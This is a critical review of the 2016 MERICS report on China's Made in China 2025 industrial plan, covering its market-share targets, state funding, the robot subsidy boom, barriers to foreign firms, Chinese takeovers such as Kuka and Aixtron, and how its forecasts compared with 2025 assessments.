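# The 2016 MERICS report on Made in China 2025

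## The report and the Chinese plan it examined

*Made in China 2025*, published in December 2016 by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, examines the Chinese industrial plan of the same name. The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the plan, a ten-year programme for high-tech industry, in May 2015. In the report, Jost Wübbeke, Mirjam Meissner, Max J. Zenglein, Jaqueline Ives and Björn Conrad argued that the plan was basically one of import substitution, in which Chinese technology would gradually replace foreign technology, first in China and then on world markets. They expected it to fall short of modernising all Chinese industry but to produce a small group of very strong companies. They urged European governments to prepare defences against takeovers by Chinese state-owned companies and other takeovers that the state financed or guided.

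Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 and committed 33 million euros to it for the following decade. The institute advises politicians and companies, and some of the report's authors had worked with both. Conrad, the institute's vice president for research, had joined a committee in 2014 to draft a China strategy for Germany's research ministry. Zenglein had surveyed German companies in China for the German Chamber of Commerce. This background probably helps explain why the report describes the troubles of foreign firms in such detail and takes a European point of view throughout.

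The report grew out of a shorter paper, *Industrie 4.0*, in which Wübbeke and Conrad asked whether German technology would help China catch up with the West. They wrote it in April 2015, a month before the plan came out. They thought German technology would help, and that German firms should sell while they could, because competitors such as ABB and General Electric were ready to supply whatever Germany withheld. The 2016 report repeats their ideas that China can become a serious competitor with a few national champions, without modernising broadly, and that foreign suppliers have a large market there for only a limited time. In 2015 their main worry was the loss of sensitive company data. By December 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea had taken over the German robot maker Kuka, another Chinese investor had bid for the machine maker Aixtron, and the new report put state-led investment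 first among the challenges it described.

### The plan

Made in China 2025 began with a study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In 2013 the academy drafted a report on how China could become a "manufacturing superpower" and adopted Industry 4.0, the German term for production by connected machines that exchange data and adjust themselves. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) started drafting the plan early in 2014. According to Wübbeke and Conrad, officials first meant it to run to 2020, then extended it to 2025, following the example of Germany's high-tech strategy. Much of the content was older, as the government had had a strategy for digitising industry since 2007. Wübbeke and colleagues consider the plan new in its scope, its resources and its coordination of scattered programmes.

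The official text, the State Council's *Made in China (2025)* (2015), describes Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong". It ranks the sector first in the world by size, but finds it reliant on other countries for core technology and high-end equipment, short of famous brands and wasteful with energy. It also describes pressure from rich countries, which were rebuilding their industry after the financial crisis, and from developing countries, which were competing for factories. At the time, the pressure from developing countries was more feared than real. Chinese minimum wages were only slightly above those of Southeast Asian neighbours, and rising pay had not yet driven factories abroad on a large scale.

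The State Council laid out three steps. By 2025 China should join the ranks of the manufacturing powers, by 2035 it should reach the middle of that group, and by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, it should stand at the front. Made in China 2025 covers the first step only. It singles out ten groups of industries:

- new-generation information technology, including chips and telecommunications
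- high-end numerically controlled machine tools and robots
- aircraft and space equipment
- marine engineering equipment and high-tech ships
- advanced railway equipment
- energy-saving and new energy vehicles
- power equipment
- agricultural machinery
- new materials
- biopharmaceuticals and high-performance medical devices

For manufacturing as a whole, the State Council set numerical indicators. These are some of them:

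| Indicator | 2015 | 2020 target | 2025 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending, per cent of revenue | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.68 |
| Invention patents per 100 million yuan of revenue | 0.44 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Key production processes under numerical control, per cent | 33 | 50 | 64 |
| Companies using digital design tools, per cent | 58 | 72 | 84 |

None of these figures concerns foreign companies or market shares, and the indicator table alone would suggest a fairly ordinary modernisation programme. MERICS bases its argument that the plan aims at import substitution on other passages, on phrases such as "indigenous innovations", and on market-share targets that appear mostly in a companion document, the Technology Roadmap. Its copy of the table also contains an error. The State Council wanted the value-added rate of manufacturing, the share of output value that manufacturers themselves add, to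 rise by two percentage points by 2020 and four by 2025. MERICS printed this as growth in industrial value-added of 7.9 and 9.9 per cent, a different and far more ambitious target, but based no argument on that row.

Vice-Premier Ma Kai headed the Leading Small Group for Constructing a Manufacturing Superpower, a committee drawn from many ministries that handled the plan's strategy and coordination. MIIT carried out the policies, and a commission of experts advised. A parallel plan, Internet Plus, aimed to digitise fields such as health, finance and transport. Ma Huateng, the head of the internet company Tencent, formulated the concept in 2014, and internet companies helped to write the guidelines.

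Wübbeke and colleagues use that contrast to emphasize what they consider the defining feature of Made in China 2025, that it works from the top down. The State Council's official principles instead put the market in the lead, with government as guide, and give the market the decisive role in allocating resources. But Wübbeke and colleagues find that companies were doing little before the state stepped in. In a survey by the consultancy Staufen, 21 per cent of Chinese companies said they were testing or using Industry 4.0 applications, compared with 40 per cent in Germany. Managers preferred cheap equipment that was good enough, workers were plentiful, and political protection spared many firms the pressure to become more productive. This is good evidence that companies were reluctant, but it does not by itself show that the state caused the boom in demand. To support that claim, Wübbeke and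 colleagues have to rely on the scale of public money and the timing.

### Smart manufacturing

Most of the report concerns smart manufacturing, the part of the plan that deals with automation and digital technology in production. The report places China within a German scheme that divides industrial history into four stages. Industry 1.0, in the late eighteenth century, was mechanical production with steam and water power. Industry 2.0, a century later, brought electric machines and mass production. Industry 3.0 began in the 1970s with industrial robots, programmable controllers and software for managing production, and most factories in rich countries still worked this way in 2016. In Industry 4.0, machines have sensors, exchange data and make some decisions on their own, such as when to request maintenance or how to fit a customer's special order into a production run.

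A few Chinese factories had already gone some way towards this last stage. Wübbeke and Conrad had described Hall 18 of the machinery maker Sany in Changsha, where linked machines continuously gather data on concrete mixer production and staff can look up the position of any workpiece. But Chinese industry as a whole still used Industry 2.0 tools and was only beginning to adopt those of Industry 3.0.

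The MERICS report calls Industry 4.0 partly a marketing term and notes that nobody has yet shown that it amounts to a fourth revolution. The report also uses the broad Chinese definition of smart manufacturing, which includes ordinary robots and computerised machine tools as well as networked factories. Much of the equipment in the Chinese smart manufacturing boom it describes is therefore of a kind that German factories had used for decades. Sales of Industry 3.0 technology such as industrial software, sensors and traditional robots grew by 10 to 25 per cent in 2015. Demand for newer technology, including cloud computing and wireless sensor networks, grew by 20 to 25 per cent.

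The report concentrates on smart manufacturing rather than covering all ten industries in equal depth, because the State Council named it the plan's main focus and Wübbeke and colleagues consider it the centrepiece. Smart manufacturing also cuts across the ten industries, since carmakers, shipyards and aircraft plants can all buy robots and production software. Wübbeke and colleagues could therefore study both the manufacturers that use the technology to make cars or refrigerators and the suppliers that make and sell the robots, sensors and software, though some firms do both.

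This choice makes the report's coverage uneven. Robots get a full case study, and aircraft makers appear as users of automation, but agricultural machinery and medical devices hardly appear outside lists and charts. When the report moves from smart manufacturing to whole national economies, as in its chart of each country's exposure to the plan, it generalises to industries that it did not study closely.

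The MERICS report, which predates China's national AI plan of 2017, mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, when it suggests that public spending on cyber defence would also help Europe's "IT and AI industries". The 2015 Chinese plan says only slightly more, with a brief call to promote neural networks in a passage on communications equipment. The report also covers related subjects, including big data, cloud computing and intelligent robots, but as tools for factories.

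### China's starting point in 2015

Robot density, the number of industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, best shows how far China had to go. Wübbeke and colleagues put it at 19 for China in 2015, compared with 176 in the United States, 301 in Germany and 531 in South Korea. In the 2015 paper, the figures were about 14 for China and 282 for Germany.

According to an endnote, the Chinese figure of 19 is based on data from the International Federation of Robotics, but MERICS adjusted it to include migrant workers as well as regular ones. Including migrants is reasonable because they work in the same factories, but it lowers the density by increasing the number of workers counted. MERICS printed neither the original figure nor the number of workers it added. The 19 is therefore not comparable with the densities the federation publishes for later years, and treating them as one series would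 make China's progress look faster than it was.

China's robot density was low because its workforce was enormous. Suppliers shipped 66,000 robots to China in 2015, more than to any other country. The best plants were also far more automated than the average. Shanghai Electric reported 461 robots per 10,000 employees at a factory for air-conditioner compressors, well above the German average. MERICS based its forecast of a few strong companies in a backward industry on this unevenness.

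### How the authors worked

The report draws mainly on Chinese policy documents, expert journals and newspaper articles. It also uses interviews with more than 60 people from companies, associations and political institutions in China and Europe. Its figures include the funding pledges of local governments and government subsidies as a share of revenue for selected robot makers, software developers and machine-tool builders, calculated from the companies' own reports for 2014 and 2015. For innovation, it uses patent counts from Fraunhofer IAO, a German applied research institute, covering filings in China, the United States and Germany from 2006 to 2016.

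The report tests its general argument with case studies of industrial robots, industrial software and 3D printing. Each compares Chinese suppliers with foreign ones, describes the state's support and ends with a forecast. Robots and software were mature technologies with strong foreign leaders, while 3D printing was young and its market still open. Software suppliers faced a further obstacle, because a company that has built its routines around one system finds it slow and expensive to change to another. These differences make the cases useful for judging whether political support was enough to close a gap, and the report's answer varies with the technology.

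Some of the report's evidence is hard for an outsider to check. The annex lists policy documents but not the people interviewed, and several endnotes cite only a personal communication with an industry expert or a manufacturer in southern China. This matters little for minor points, such as the price of Chinese business software. It matters more for the claim that ministries appear to use internal or semi-official documents to pass local-content targets to companies, and so avoid openly breaching world trade rules. The source given for that claim is "communication with industry specialists". People who do business in China have good reasons to stay anonymous, and the report hedges the claim, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

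Success stories raise a different problem, because they come from companies and officials with an interest in reporting success. The table of leading factories draws on company publications. A survey that found a 20 per cent fall in operating costs in pilot projects came from MIIT, the ministry that ran the programme, and covered 15 projects that had gone particularly well. Such figures can show what the best plants achieved, but they are a poor guide to how the policy affected other plants.

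MERICS acknowledges that the local data are incomplete. Most cities and provinces did not disclose what they spent, and MERICS counted pledges for industrial robots alone, so it presumes that the true sum for smart manufacturing was many times higher. Its total of local output targets for robots covers only 25 of nearly 40 industrial parks. Both totals therefore understate what local governments promised. The count of pledges also does not show how much of the promised money reached companies.

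Wübbeke and colleagues trust their patent figures least. By Fraunhofer's count, Chinese applications for Industry 4.0 technology overtook American ones in 2011. The report first takes the figures as a sign that China will soon contribute important innovations in the most advanced technologies, but a page later it concludes that they are a poor measure of how innovative Chinese firms are. The government rewarded companies for registering patents regardless of quality, patent offices accepted a smaller share of the Chinese applications, and nearly half of the Chinese applications concerned uses of the technology, compared with roughly a fifth in Germany and the United States.

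## How the report says China supports its companies

### Targets for market shares

The plan's most direct evidence of import substitution is a target for parts and materials. According to Wübbeke and colleagues, the State Council wanted Chinese suppliers to hold 70 per cent of the domestic market for "basic core components and important basic materials" by 2025. For finished products, the report relies on figures from the Technology Roadmap, which cover products from phone chips to tractors.

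The original, 国家制造强国建设战略咨询委员会's *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术路线图* (2015), came from the commission of experts that advised the government on the plan. These are some of the shares of the Chinese market that the commission set for Chinese products, in per cent:

| Product | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots of Chinese brands | 50 | 70 or more |
| Core components for robots | 50 | 70 |
| High-end machine tools and basic manufacturing equipment | over 70 | over 80 |
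| New energy vehicles of Chinese brands | 70 or more | 80 or more |
| Industrial software | over 30 (low and middle range) | over 50 |
| Mobile phone chips | 35 | 40 |
| Large tractors and cotton harvesters | 30 | 60 |
| Large airliners | over 5 | over 10 |

Wübbeke and colleagues give the 2025 target for robots as 70 per cent in their summary but 80 per cent in their case study, where they cite the Roadmap for the figure. The correct figure is 70 per cent or more. The 80 per cent target is for machine tools, which come just before robots in the Roadmap, so Wübbeke and colleagues may have copied the wrong line.

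Wübbeke and colleagues also describe the robot target as a share of robots "produced in China", which makes it sound milder than it was. The commission counted Chinese brands, so a robot that a foreign company built in China would not have counted. For phone chips, it counted Chinese-made products but left out those of Taiwanese companies. In the chapter on railways, it gave "import substitution" as the aim for train brakes. It also set targets for shares of foreign markets, including 40 per cent for mobile network equipment and 60 per cent for optical communication equipment by 2025. Wübbeke and colleagues chart only the domestic shares, although the foreign ones would have supported their claim that China also wanted to displace foreign technology on world markets.

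MIIT, the industry ministry, denied that any of this was policy. It said that the plan would not create a new system of local-content rules, and that the Roadmap was a scientific document by 48 academicians and more than 400 experts. Wübbeke and colleagues reply that Vice-Premier Ma Kai had officially endorsed the Roadmap. They give no source, but the endorsement is plausible. CSET's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), a partial translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the commission that published the Roadmap as led by a vice-premier. Wübbeke and colleagues' annex lists MIIT as the publisher, which would make the ministry's denial hard to believe, but the commission published the Roadmap in its own name.

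The preface to the Roadmap is better evidence than the endorsement. The commission calls the Roadmap a consulting report there, which partly supports the ministry. But it also hopes that banks and investors will use the Roadmap to choose which companies and projects to support, and it offers the document to government departments at every level as a reference for their own support. This makes the Roadmap much more than a scientific document, though it falls short of setting quotas. Some of the numbers are also ambiguous. The phone-chip shares are listed under goals, but in the Chinese text they are "expected" to reach 35 and 40 per cent. CSET's English version omits "expected".

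The targets therefore show what Chinese planners wanted, but Wübbeke and colleagues had little evidence of whether officials enforced them. The German ambassador wrote to the MIIT minister, Miao Wei, to ask about localisation targets for electric vehicles, but had not received an answer by the time they published the report.

### Public money

The government had several ways to pay for these ambitions. It could buy shares in companies through investment funds, give them grants and tax relief, or pay part of the price when a factory bought a robot. Wübbeke and colleagues describe all of these, and their largest figures are for the funds:

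| Fund | Billion yuan | Billion euros |
|---|---|---|
| National Integrated Circuit Fund | 139 | 19 |
| Emerging Industries Investment Fund | 40 | 5.4 |
| Advanced Manufacturing Fund | 20 | 2.7 |

The Advanced Manufacturing Fund is the one most closely tied to the plan. The central government paid in 6 billion yuan. Two state-owned companies, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the State Development and Investment Corporation, paid in 5 billion and 4 billion, and Liaoning and Guangdong provinces added 1 billion each. By 2016 the fund had bought shares worth 1.5 billion yuan in BYD, which makes batteries and electric cars, and had invested in a joint venture of Shanghai robot makers. The much larger Integrated Circuit Fund served the semiconductor industry. The commission proposed enlarging it or adding second and third rounds, in the same document that contains the targets.

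To show how large these sums were, Wübbeke and colleagues compare them with the 200 million euros that the German federal government had so far provided for research on Industry 4.0. The Advanced Manufacturing Fund alone was more than thirteen times as large. But a fund that buys shares in BYD can sell them again, whereas a research grant is gone once it is spent. If the fund pays the market price, the company may receive hardly any subsidy. The fund subsidizes the company only to the extent that it offers better terms than a private investor would, such as a higher price or more patience with losses, and Wübbeke and colleagues did not estimate that amount. Not all of the fund's 20 billion yuan was budget money, either. The central government's own contribution was 6 billion yuan, or about 0.8 billion euros, which is four times the German figure.

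A fairer comparison would include only research funding for both countries. The only Chinese research funding figure in the report is a pledge of more than 400 million yuan (about 54 million euros at the report's exchange rate) for 3D printing over four to five years. China may well have spent more than Germany on research across all of smart manufacturing, but the thirteenfold gap doesn't show that it did. The German figure also leaves out spending by the federal states and companies, which did much of the work themselves in Germany.

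Local governments probably mattered more for robots. Wübbeke and colleagues found specific pledges in 21 cities and 5 provinces totaling nearly 40 billion yuan, twice the Advanced Manufacturing Fund. Most covered 2015 to 2017. The pledges were for subsidies rather than investments, which makes them more like the German grants, although they paid for production and purchases as well as research.

The report also compares subsidies with company revenue. For some software developers, subsidies came to between 1 and 6 per cent of revenue. Because profit is much smaller than revenue, subsidies of this size can determine whether a company makes money. A company with a profit margin of 5 per cent and subsidies worth 6 per cent of revenue would lose money without them. The robot maker Estun would have made a loss in 2015 without subsidies. The report doesn't make the same calculation for foreign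 competitors, many of which also receive public support, so its figures show how dependent these companies were on the state, but not how much of an advantage they had.

### The robot boom

Robots received more political support than any other manufacturing technology. Many local governments refunded buyers 15 to 30 per cent of the price. Wübbeke and colleagues report that the least advanced Chinese manufacturers would hardly buy equipment that took longer than one or two years to pay off, so a subsidy of this size could lead many more of them to buy robots. In a hypothetical case, a robot costs 200,000 yuan and saves a factory 75,000 yuan a year in wages. Without a subsidy, it pays for itself in about two years and eight months. With a 30 per cent subsidy, the factory pays 140,000 yuan and recovers the money in less than two years.

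The orders gave Chinese robot makers sales and experience. According to the report, these companies held about 30 per cent of the home market in 2015, up from under 5 per cent five years earlier, mostly thanks to simple machines such as loading robots. The 30 per cent figure is uncertain, because the report gives no source for it and the headline of a Chinese newspaper article it cites on subsidies gives a share of only 8 per cent. The two figures may cover different types of robot. Both were far below the Roadmap's target of 50 per cent for 2020. Chinese makers missed that target, with a share of 27 per cent that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *中国发布机器人产业新的五年规划，力争引领全球* (2022).

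Part of the subsidy also went indirectly to foreign component makers. Gear reducers, servo motors and controllers made up more than 70 per cent of the cost of producing a robot, and Chinese robot makers bought these mainly from foreign suppliers. This helps explain why the commission set a separate target for components.

The same payments led to waste. Combined support for producers and buyers could reach 100 per cent of a robot's price, at which point its quality hardly mattered. More than 800 robot companies had registered in China, about half of them in 2015. Most had not reached mass production, and Wübbeke and colleagues say that many existed only to collect subsidies. Some factories removed their robots because they were too expensive or too complicated to run.

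Competition between local governments made this worse. Each wanted to host the new industry, and officials trying to outdo their rivals often went well beyond the national targets. The commission had envisioned five to eight robot clusters by 2020, with two or three leading companies, but local governments opened or planned nearly 40 robot parks.

The output targets that Wübbeke and colleagues could find for these parks added up to 716 billion yuan by 2020. MIIT expected a market of 100 billion yuan for industrial robots and 30 billion for service robots, such as those that clean or help in hospitals, so the targets were five and a half times the expected demand. They were more than three and a half times a more generous forecast of 200 billion yuan, and they exceeded even the 600 billion that the Chinese robot industry's own alliance forecast for 2025.

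The calculation is imprecise because output can differ from market size when robots are exported, and because gears may be counted twice if one park makes them and another builds them into robots. But half of the 716 billion yuan could be double counting and the total would still be almost three times the ministry's estimate. The larger uncertainty is that these were targets, and a local government can announce a target without anyone building a factory. That seems to have happened with most of them. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Robotics Industry to Quicken Annual Sales Growth to Over 20%*, the industry's revenue passed 100 billion yuan in 2020, which is near the ministry's estimate and about a seventh of the parks' combined target.

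Feng Fei, vice-minister of industry and information technology, called another round of duplicate construction the biggest worry in carrying out the plan. In solar and wind power, local subsidies had already led to too many factories. Prices collapsed, and companies with shrinking margins turned out cheap products instead of developing better ones. Overcapacity in China could also hurt foreign robot makers, because surplus robots could end up on world markets at very low prices.

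### Barriers for foreign companies

Wübbeke and colleagues describe a policy that both supported Chinese companies and put obstacles in the way of their foreign competitors. The simplest obstacle was in public procurement, where the state could decline to buy foreign products, as it increasingly did in information technology. In the past, it had also required local content in public wind power projects.

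Security rules could have the same effect without mentioning nationality. Since 2007 the Multi-Level Protection Scheme had limited foreign security software in state institutions. After Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013, the government tightened its rules and began to classify products as "secure and controllable". The official lists of trustworthy cloud services, for example, included no foreign ones. China plainly had some genuine security reasons for such rules after Snowden, but the rules also shut out competitors, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the aim was security or protecting Chinese companies.

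Data rules affected foreign manufacturers as well as suppliers. Foreign companies needed a licence to use encryption devices, which was very hard to get, so some broke the rules to protect their data. Under the Cyber Security Law of November 2016, operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and transport had to keep customer data inside China. This is a problem for a machine builder that wants to monitor its machines in China from a service centre in Germany, because it has to send encrypted data across the border. Wübbeke and colleagues also suggest that officials might pass on foreign companies' secrets to Chinese rivals, but they give no example of this happening.

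China was generally willing to follow international technical standards, and its basic design for smart manufacturing closely resembled the German one. But in some fields it had set its own standards, such as WAPI for wireless networks and those for electric car charging stations. (The report also lists "FDD-LTE" for mobile networks, probably a slip for TD-LTE, the variant that China promoted.) Chinese standards matched international ones much less often in cloud computing, industrial software and big data than in basic matters such as safety. Where standards differed, a foreign supplier might have to redesign its product for China or pay royalties on Chinese patents.

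In 2016 few of these barriers applied to robots or machine tools, where the state still encouraged foreign companies to build factories. But Wübbeke and colleagues argued that China opens a market while it needs foreign technology and closes it once its own companies can take over. They expected it to start closing the smart manufacturing market around 2020.

This is sensible, because a ban on foreign robots would hurt the Chinese carmakers and electronics firms that the plan is also meant to modernise, but would do less harm once Chinese robots are good enough. However, the claim rests mostly on what had happened in information technology, where Cisco, IBM and Qualcomm had already suffered. Security worries explain a good part of that, and they apply less obviously to a welding robot. Wübbeke and colleagues answer that machines were going online and would come under the same rules, which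 is a reasonable argument for software and connected equipment but a weaker one for gears and motors.

### Takeovers abroad

Chinese companies that could not catch up fast enough at home could buy technology abroad. Wübbeke and colleagues welcome most Chinese investment and object only to state-led investment, which they think could slowly erode the technological lead of industrial countries. Ding Wenwu, who headed the Integrated Circuit Fund, had described acquisitions abroad as an opportunity to attract talent and obtain technology. Wübbeke and colleagues illustrate what might follow with Magnequench, an American maker of permanent magnets. Two Chinese state-owned companies took it over in the late 1990s, copied its plant in China and closed the American one. The example is clear, but it is only one case and predates the plan by almost twenty years.

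The report lists 16 Chinese bids for foreign automation companies, and the increase is clear, with 11 of them completed or announced between January and October 2016. The state's role is less clear, because the report marks only six of the 16 buyers as majority state-owned. For the other ten, a claim of state involvement has to rest on who financed or guided the deal, which takes some investigation to establish. For example, AGIC, which bought the Italian company Gimatic, was a privately owned fund based in Germany, but 550 million dollars of its money came from China Investment Corporation, China's sovereign wealth fund.

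The best-documented state link is in Beijing JAC Capital's purchase of the radio-frequency power business of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, in December 2015. Wübbeke and colleagues trace 51 per cent of the buyer's ownership through the investment companies JIC Capital Management and JIC Technology Investment to China Jianyin Investment, then to Central Huijin Investment, China Investment Corporation and finally the State Council. Private investors held the other 49 per cent through a partnership. JIC Capital called itself a private fund management company on its website, a description that Wübbeke and colleagues reasonably consider misleading.

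Majority state ownership of the buyer is therefore documented. It is an inference from that ownership that the State Council wanted this particular business or helped choose it. Five layers of companies lie between the State Council and the buyer, and a state-owned fund manager can also buy a company to make money.

Aixtron, a German company, makes machines for producing the semiconductors used in LEDs and solar cells, and had only one competitor worldwide. In May 2016 it received a bid from Grand Chip Investment, a German company with a Luxembourg parent of the same name. The parent belonged to Fujian Grand Chip Investment, a Chinese partnership owned, according to Wübbeke and colleagues, by a private businessman, Liu Zhendong.

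The state was involved through Sino IC Leasing, a subsidiary of the Integrated Circuit Fund, which offered a loan of 500 million euros for the purchase. The evidence for this is strong because it comes from the statement on the offer that Aixtron's own boards filed with the American stock market regulator. Wübbeke and colleagues also name a second state participant, Xiamen Bohao Investment, which they say belonged to the city of Xiamen. For the wider network, they rely on press reports, mainly in the German business magazine *Capital*.

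Their most serious suggestion concerns what happened before the bid. In December 2015 a Chinese customer, San'an Optoelectronics, cancelled a large order, and Aixtron's share price fell sharply. Less than six months later the offer arrived. San'an had ties to several of the parties behind it:

- Its parent company owned shares in Sino IC Leasing, the lender.
- The Integrated Circuit Fund had invested in San'an and held 9 per cent of it.
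- Xiamen Bohao had bought San'an's bonds.

Wübbeke and colleagues call the sequence alarming and write that some facts point to a close relationship between the customer and the investors. They do not quite say that San'an cancelled the order to make Aixtron cheap, though a reader will easily conclude this. The cancellation, the fall in the share price and the financial ties are facts, but the plan that would connect them is a guess. The report cites no message, contract or witness showing that San'an knew a bid was coming when it cancelled, and Aixtron had already made large losses, so it might have needed an investor anyway. The ties are close enough to justify an investigation, but they do not prove that anyone manipulated the price.

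Midea's purchase of Kuka is the most famous of these deals and the one that least fits the idea of state-led investment. By August 2016 Midea had 94.5 per cent of the German robot maker. Wübbeke and colleagues describe Midea as mostly private, say that it "purportedly" paid with private money, and call the deal rather unproblematic from a business point of view. But they think it will harm Germany's position in robotics, because Kuka's knowledge is likely to reach Midea in the long run. Midea had promised not to transfer Kuka's intellectual property, but only until 2023.

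Private takeovers complicate the report's argument. If the danger is that technology leaves the country, a private buyer can take it as easily as a state-owned one. A government that examined only state-led bids would have allowed the sale of Kuka, Germany's best-known robot company, to Midea, a private Chinese company.

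## What the report predicted and what happened

Wübbeke and colleagues thought it very likely that the plan would fail to upgrade Chinese industry as a whole by 2025, but would turn a small group of manufacturers and technology suppliers into some of the strongest competitors in the world. They did not say how many companies they meant by a small group, or how many factories would have to modernise for industry as a whole to count as upgraded, so the forecast fits a wide range of results.

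Wübbeke and colleagues had other reasons besides wasteful subsidies to doubt that Chinese industry would upgrade broadly. The economy was slowing, and companies with debts and spare capacity were buying less equipment. Skilled workers were scarce. The researchers also thought that job losses would make officials less enthusiastic about upgrading. The appliance maker Haier had laid off 26,000 people, 18 per cent of its staff, after investing heavily in digital factories.

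### Three groups of manufacturers

The forecast depends on dividing Chinese manufacturers into frontrunners, hopefuls and latecomers, based on how advanced their production was and how much they needed government policy to improve it.

Haier, a frontrunner, launched an "internet factory" programme in 2012, and its refrigerator plant in Shenyang cut the time from order to delivery from fifteen days to seven. Between 2012 and 2015 its revenue outside China rose from about 8 billion yuan to more than 18 billion. Wübbeke and colleagues attribute some of this growth to modern production but say products and branding mattered just as much, and the sales figures don't show how much each contributed. Frontrunners had modernised for business reasons, often before the state offered help, so bad policy would do them little harm.

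AVIC, a state-owned aircraft and defence company, was one of the "hopefuls", companies moving from the electric machines of Industry 2.0 to the robots and software of Industry 3.0. Most hopefuls would not have paid for the move without a push from the government. AVIC drew up a smart manufacturing plan alongside the national one and started four pilot projects. Its subsidiary Changhe built a factory that was too advanced for the rest of its production. Wübbeke and colleagues feared that such projects would put hopefuls off new technology altogether. But if the policy worked, many hopefuls could become frontrunners, and the size of the Chinese challenge depended mostly on them.

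Latecomers were the largest group of companies, but the report names none of them. It describes them as companies, many small and private, that made cheap goods with cheap labour and basic machines. A garment maker with rows of simple sewing machines would be one example. Many owners preferred to invest spare money in property, and their companies received little of the plan's funding.

### Three phases for foreign companies

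Wübbeke and colleagues expected foreign companies to go through three phases. In the first, until about 2020, suppliers of robots, software and machine tools would enjoy "golden years", because Chinese factories wanted equipment that Chinese suppliers could not yet make. In the second, from about 2020 to 2025, the government would close the market as Chinese suppliers improved.

Wübbeke and colleagues described two possible outcomes for the third phase, after 2025, and said that both could occur at once in different industries. If the plan succeeded, China would lower its barriers because its companies would no longer need them, and foreign companies would lose market share both in China and in their home markets. If it failed, the barriers would stay, but foreign companies would keep their technological lead and face only a few strong Chinese rivals. Allowing for both outcomes was realistic,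 but it also means that almost no mixture of results could prove the prediction for this phase wrong.

### The exposure chart

The exposure chart covers whole countries rather than companies. Its vertical axis shows manufacturing's share of GDP, and its horizontal axis shows the share of manufacturing value added that comes from high-tech industries. Countries near the top right are highly exposed.

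Three imaginary countries show how it works. All the figures are invented:

| Country | Manufacturing, per cent of GDP | High-tech share of manufacturing, per cent | High-tech manufacturing, per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| C | 25 | 20 | 5 |

Country A would appear towards the top right of the chart, B lower down and C further left. The last column multiplies the two shares, and the chart does not show this product. If Chinese competitors took a tenth of each country's high-tech output, A would directly lose 1.25 per cent of GDP, and B and C would each lose 0.5 per cent.

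Wübbeke and colleagues named the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Hungary, Japan and South Korea as the countries most vulnerable if the plan succeeded. In all six, the industries the plan targeted supplied more than 40 per cent of industrial value added. Wübbeke and colleagues call these industries "high- and medium-tech" in the text but only "high-tech" on the chart's axis. The wider label is more accurate because the largest industries affected were cars and machinery.

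The chart measures how much a country has to lose, but not how likely it is to lose it. It has no figures for trade with China, so a country that sells its machines mainly to its neighbours looks the same as one that depends on Chinese customers. It also does not account for how good local companies are, so a country whose machine makers are ten years ahead of their Chinese rivals can appear at the same point as one whose makers compete on price. The chart also leaves out the gains to manufacturers that buy cheaper Chinese equipment, which the report lists among the opportunities for foreign companies.

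### The results in 2025

Several organisations assessed the plan in its final year. In *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) found that Chinese companies had taken market share from foreign ones in every targeted sector, but in most sectors still lagged behind in global revenue and the most advanced technology. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2025), which advises the US Congress, found in *Made in China 2025: Evaluating China's Performance* that China had broadly met its goals in about half the sectors.

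The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China was more reserved in its own 2025 study. According to the Commission's summary, the chamber counted China as a technological leader in shipbuilding, new energy vehicles and electrical equipment, but found that China still relied heavily on foreign suppliers in the other seven sectors.

Some of the disagreement comes from what each organisation measured. Boullenois and colleagues gave railway equipment their top grade on all four of their tests, which covered imports, dependence on foreign firms, technology and global competitiveness. The Commission marked China down because foreign sales made up only 16 per cent of its train makers' revenue, against a target of 40 per cent. The Commission counted medicine as a success, largely because of new drugs, even though hospitals still bought most of their imaging equipment from abroad. Boullenois and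 colleagues gave medicine their lowest grade for dependence on imports and on foreign firms.

Both chambers represent companies that compete with Chinese ones, and the Commission's job is to look for security risks. This gives them reasons to stress unfair barriers and Chinese strength, so their findings of Chinese weakness are somewhat more credible.

The forecasts of 2016 come out as follows:

| Forecast | Result by 2025 | Verdict |
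|---|---|---|
| Broad upgrading fails | Gains in every targeted sector; little evidence on ordinary factories | Too cautious about industries, open for factories |
| Robots: medium catch-up | 52 per cent of the home market, mainly in cheaper models | About right |
| Industrial software: slow catch-up | Targets partly met, with the best results in cloud services | About right |
| 3D printing: fast catch-up | Absent from the Commission's grades and Rhodium's lists of targets | Untested |
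| Market closes from 2020 to 2025 | 58 per cent of European firms missed business because of barriers in 2024, up from 42 per cent in 2022 | Right in some industries |
| Pressure on exposed countries | Chinese brands' share of the EU electric car market rose from under 1 to 8 per cent in four years | Right for cars, weaker for machine tools |

### Robots and software

The Commission's figure of 52 per cent for robots covers the first three quarters of 2024. The Commission says the Chinese share almost tripled from 18 per cent in 2015. Boullenois and colleagues put the 2015 share at 29 per cent, close to the figure in the 2016 report, which would mean the share less than doubled. The International Federation of Robotics gave 27 per cent for 2020, so nearly all the growth may have come after that year. Boullenois and colleagues also describe a late surge of almost 20 percentage points in two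 years.

As the 2016 report predicted, Chinese robot makers advanced first in simpler machines. In 2021 they had only 18 per cent of the Chinese market for heavy six-axis robots, the kind that lifts and welds car bodies. The report's prediction that the leading Chinese companies would offer cutting-edge technology by 2025 was too optimistic. The Commission found that Estun, Siasun and Efort each had less than 2 per cent of the world market by value. China reached its goal of having a company among the world's top five only through Midea's purchase of Kuka.

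Wübbeke and colleagues also hoped that foreign makers could sell as many robots as before in a growing market, even with a smaller share of it. Foreign makers in fact sold more. According to the Commission, yearly installations in China tripled between 2015 and 2024. If the foreign share fell from 70 to 48 per cent over that period, foreign makers sold 144 robots in 2024 for every 70 they sold in 2015. The Commission gives a lower Chinese share for 2015, and so a higher foreign one, but even on that figure foreign sales grew by about three-quarters.

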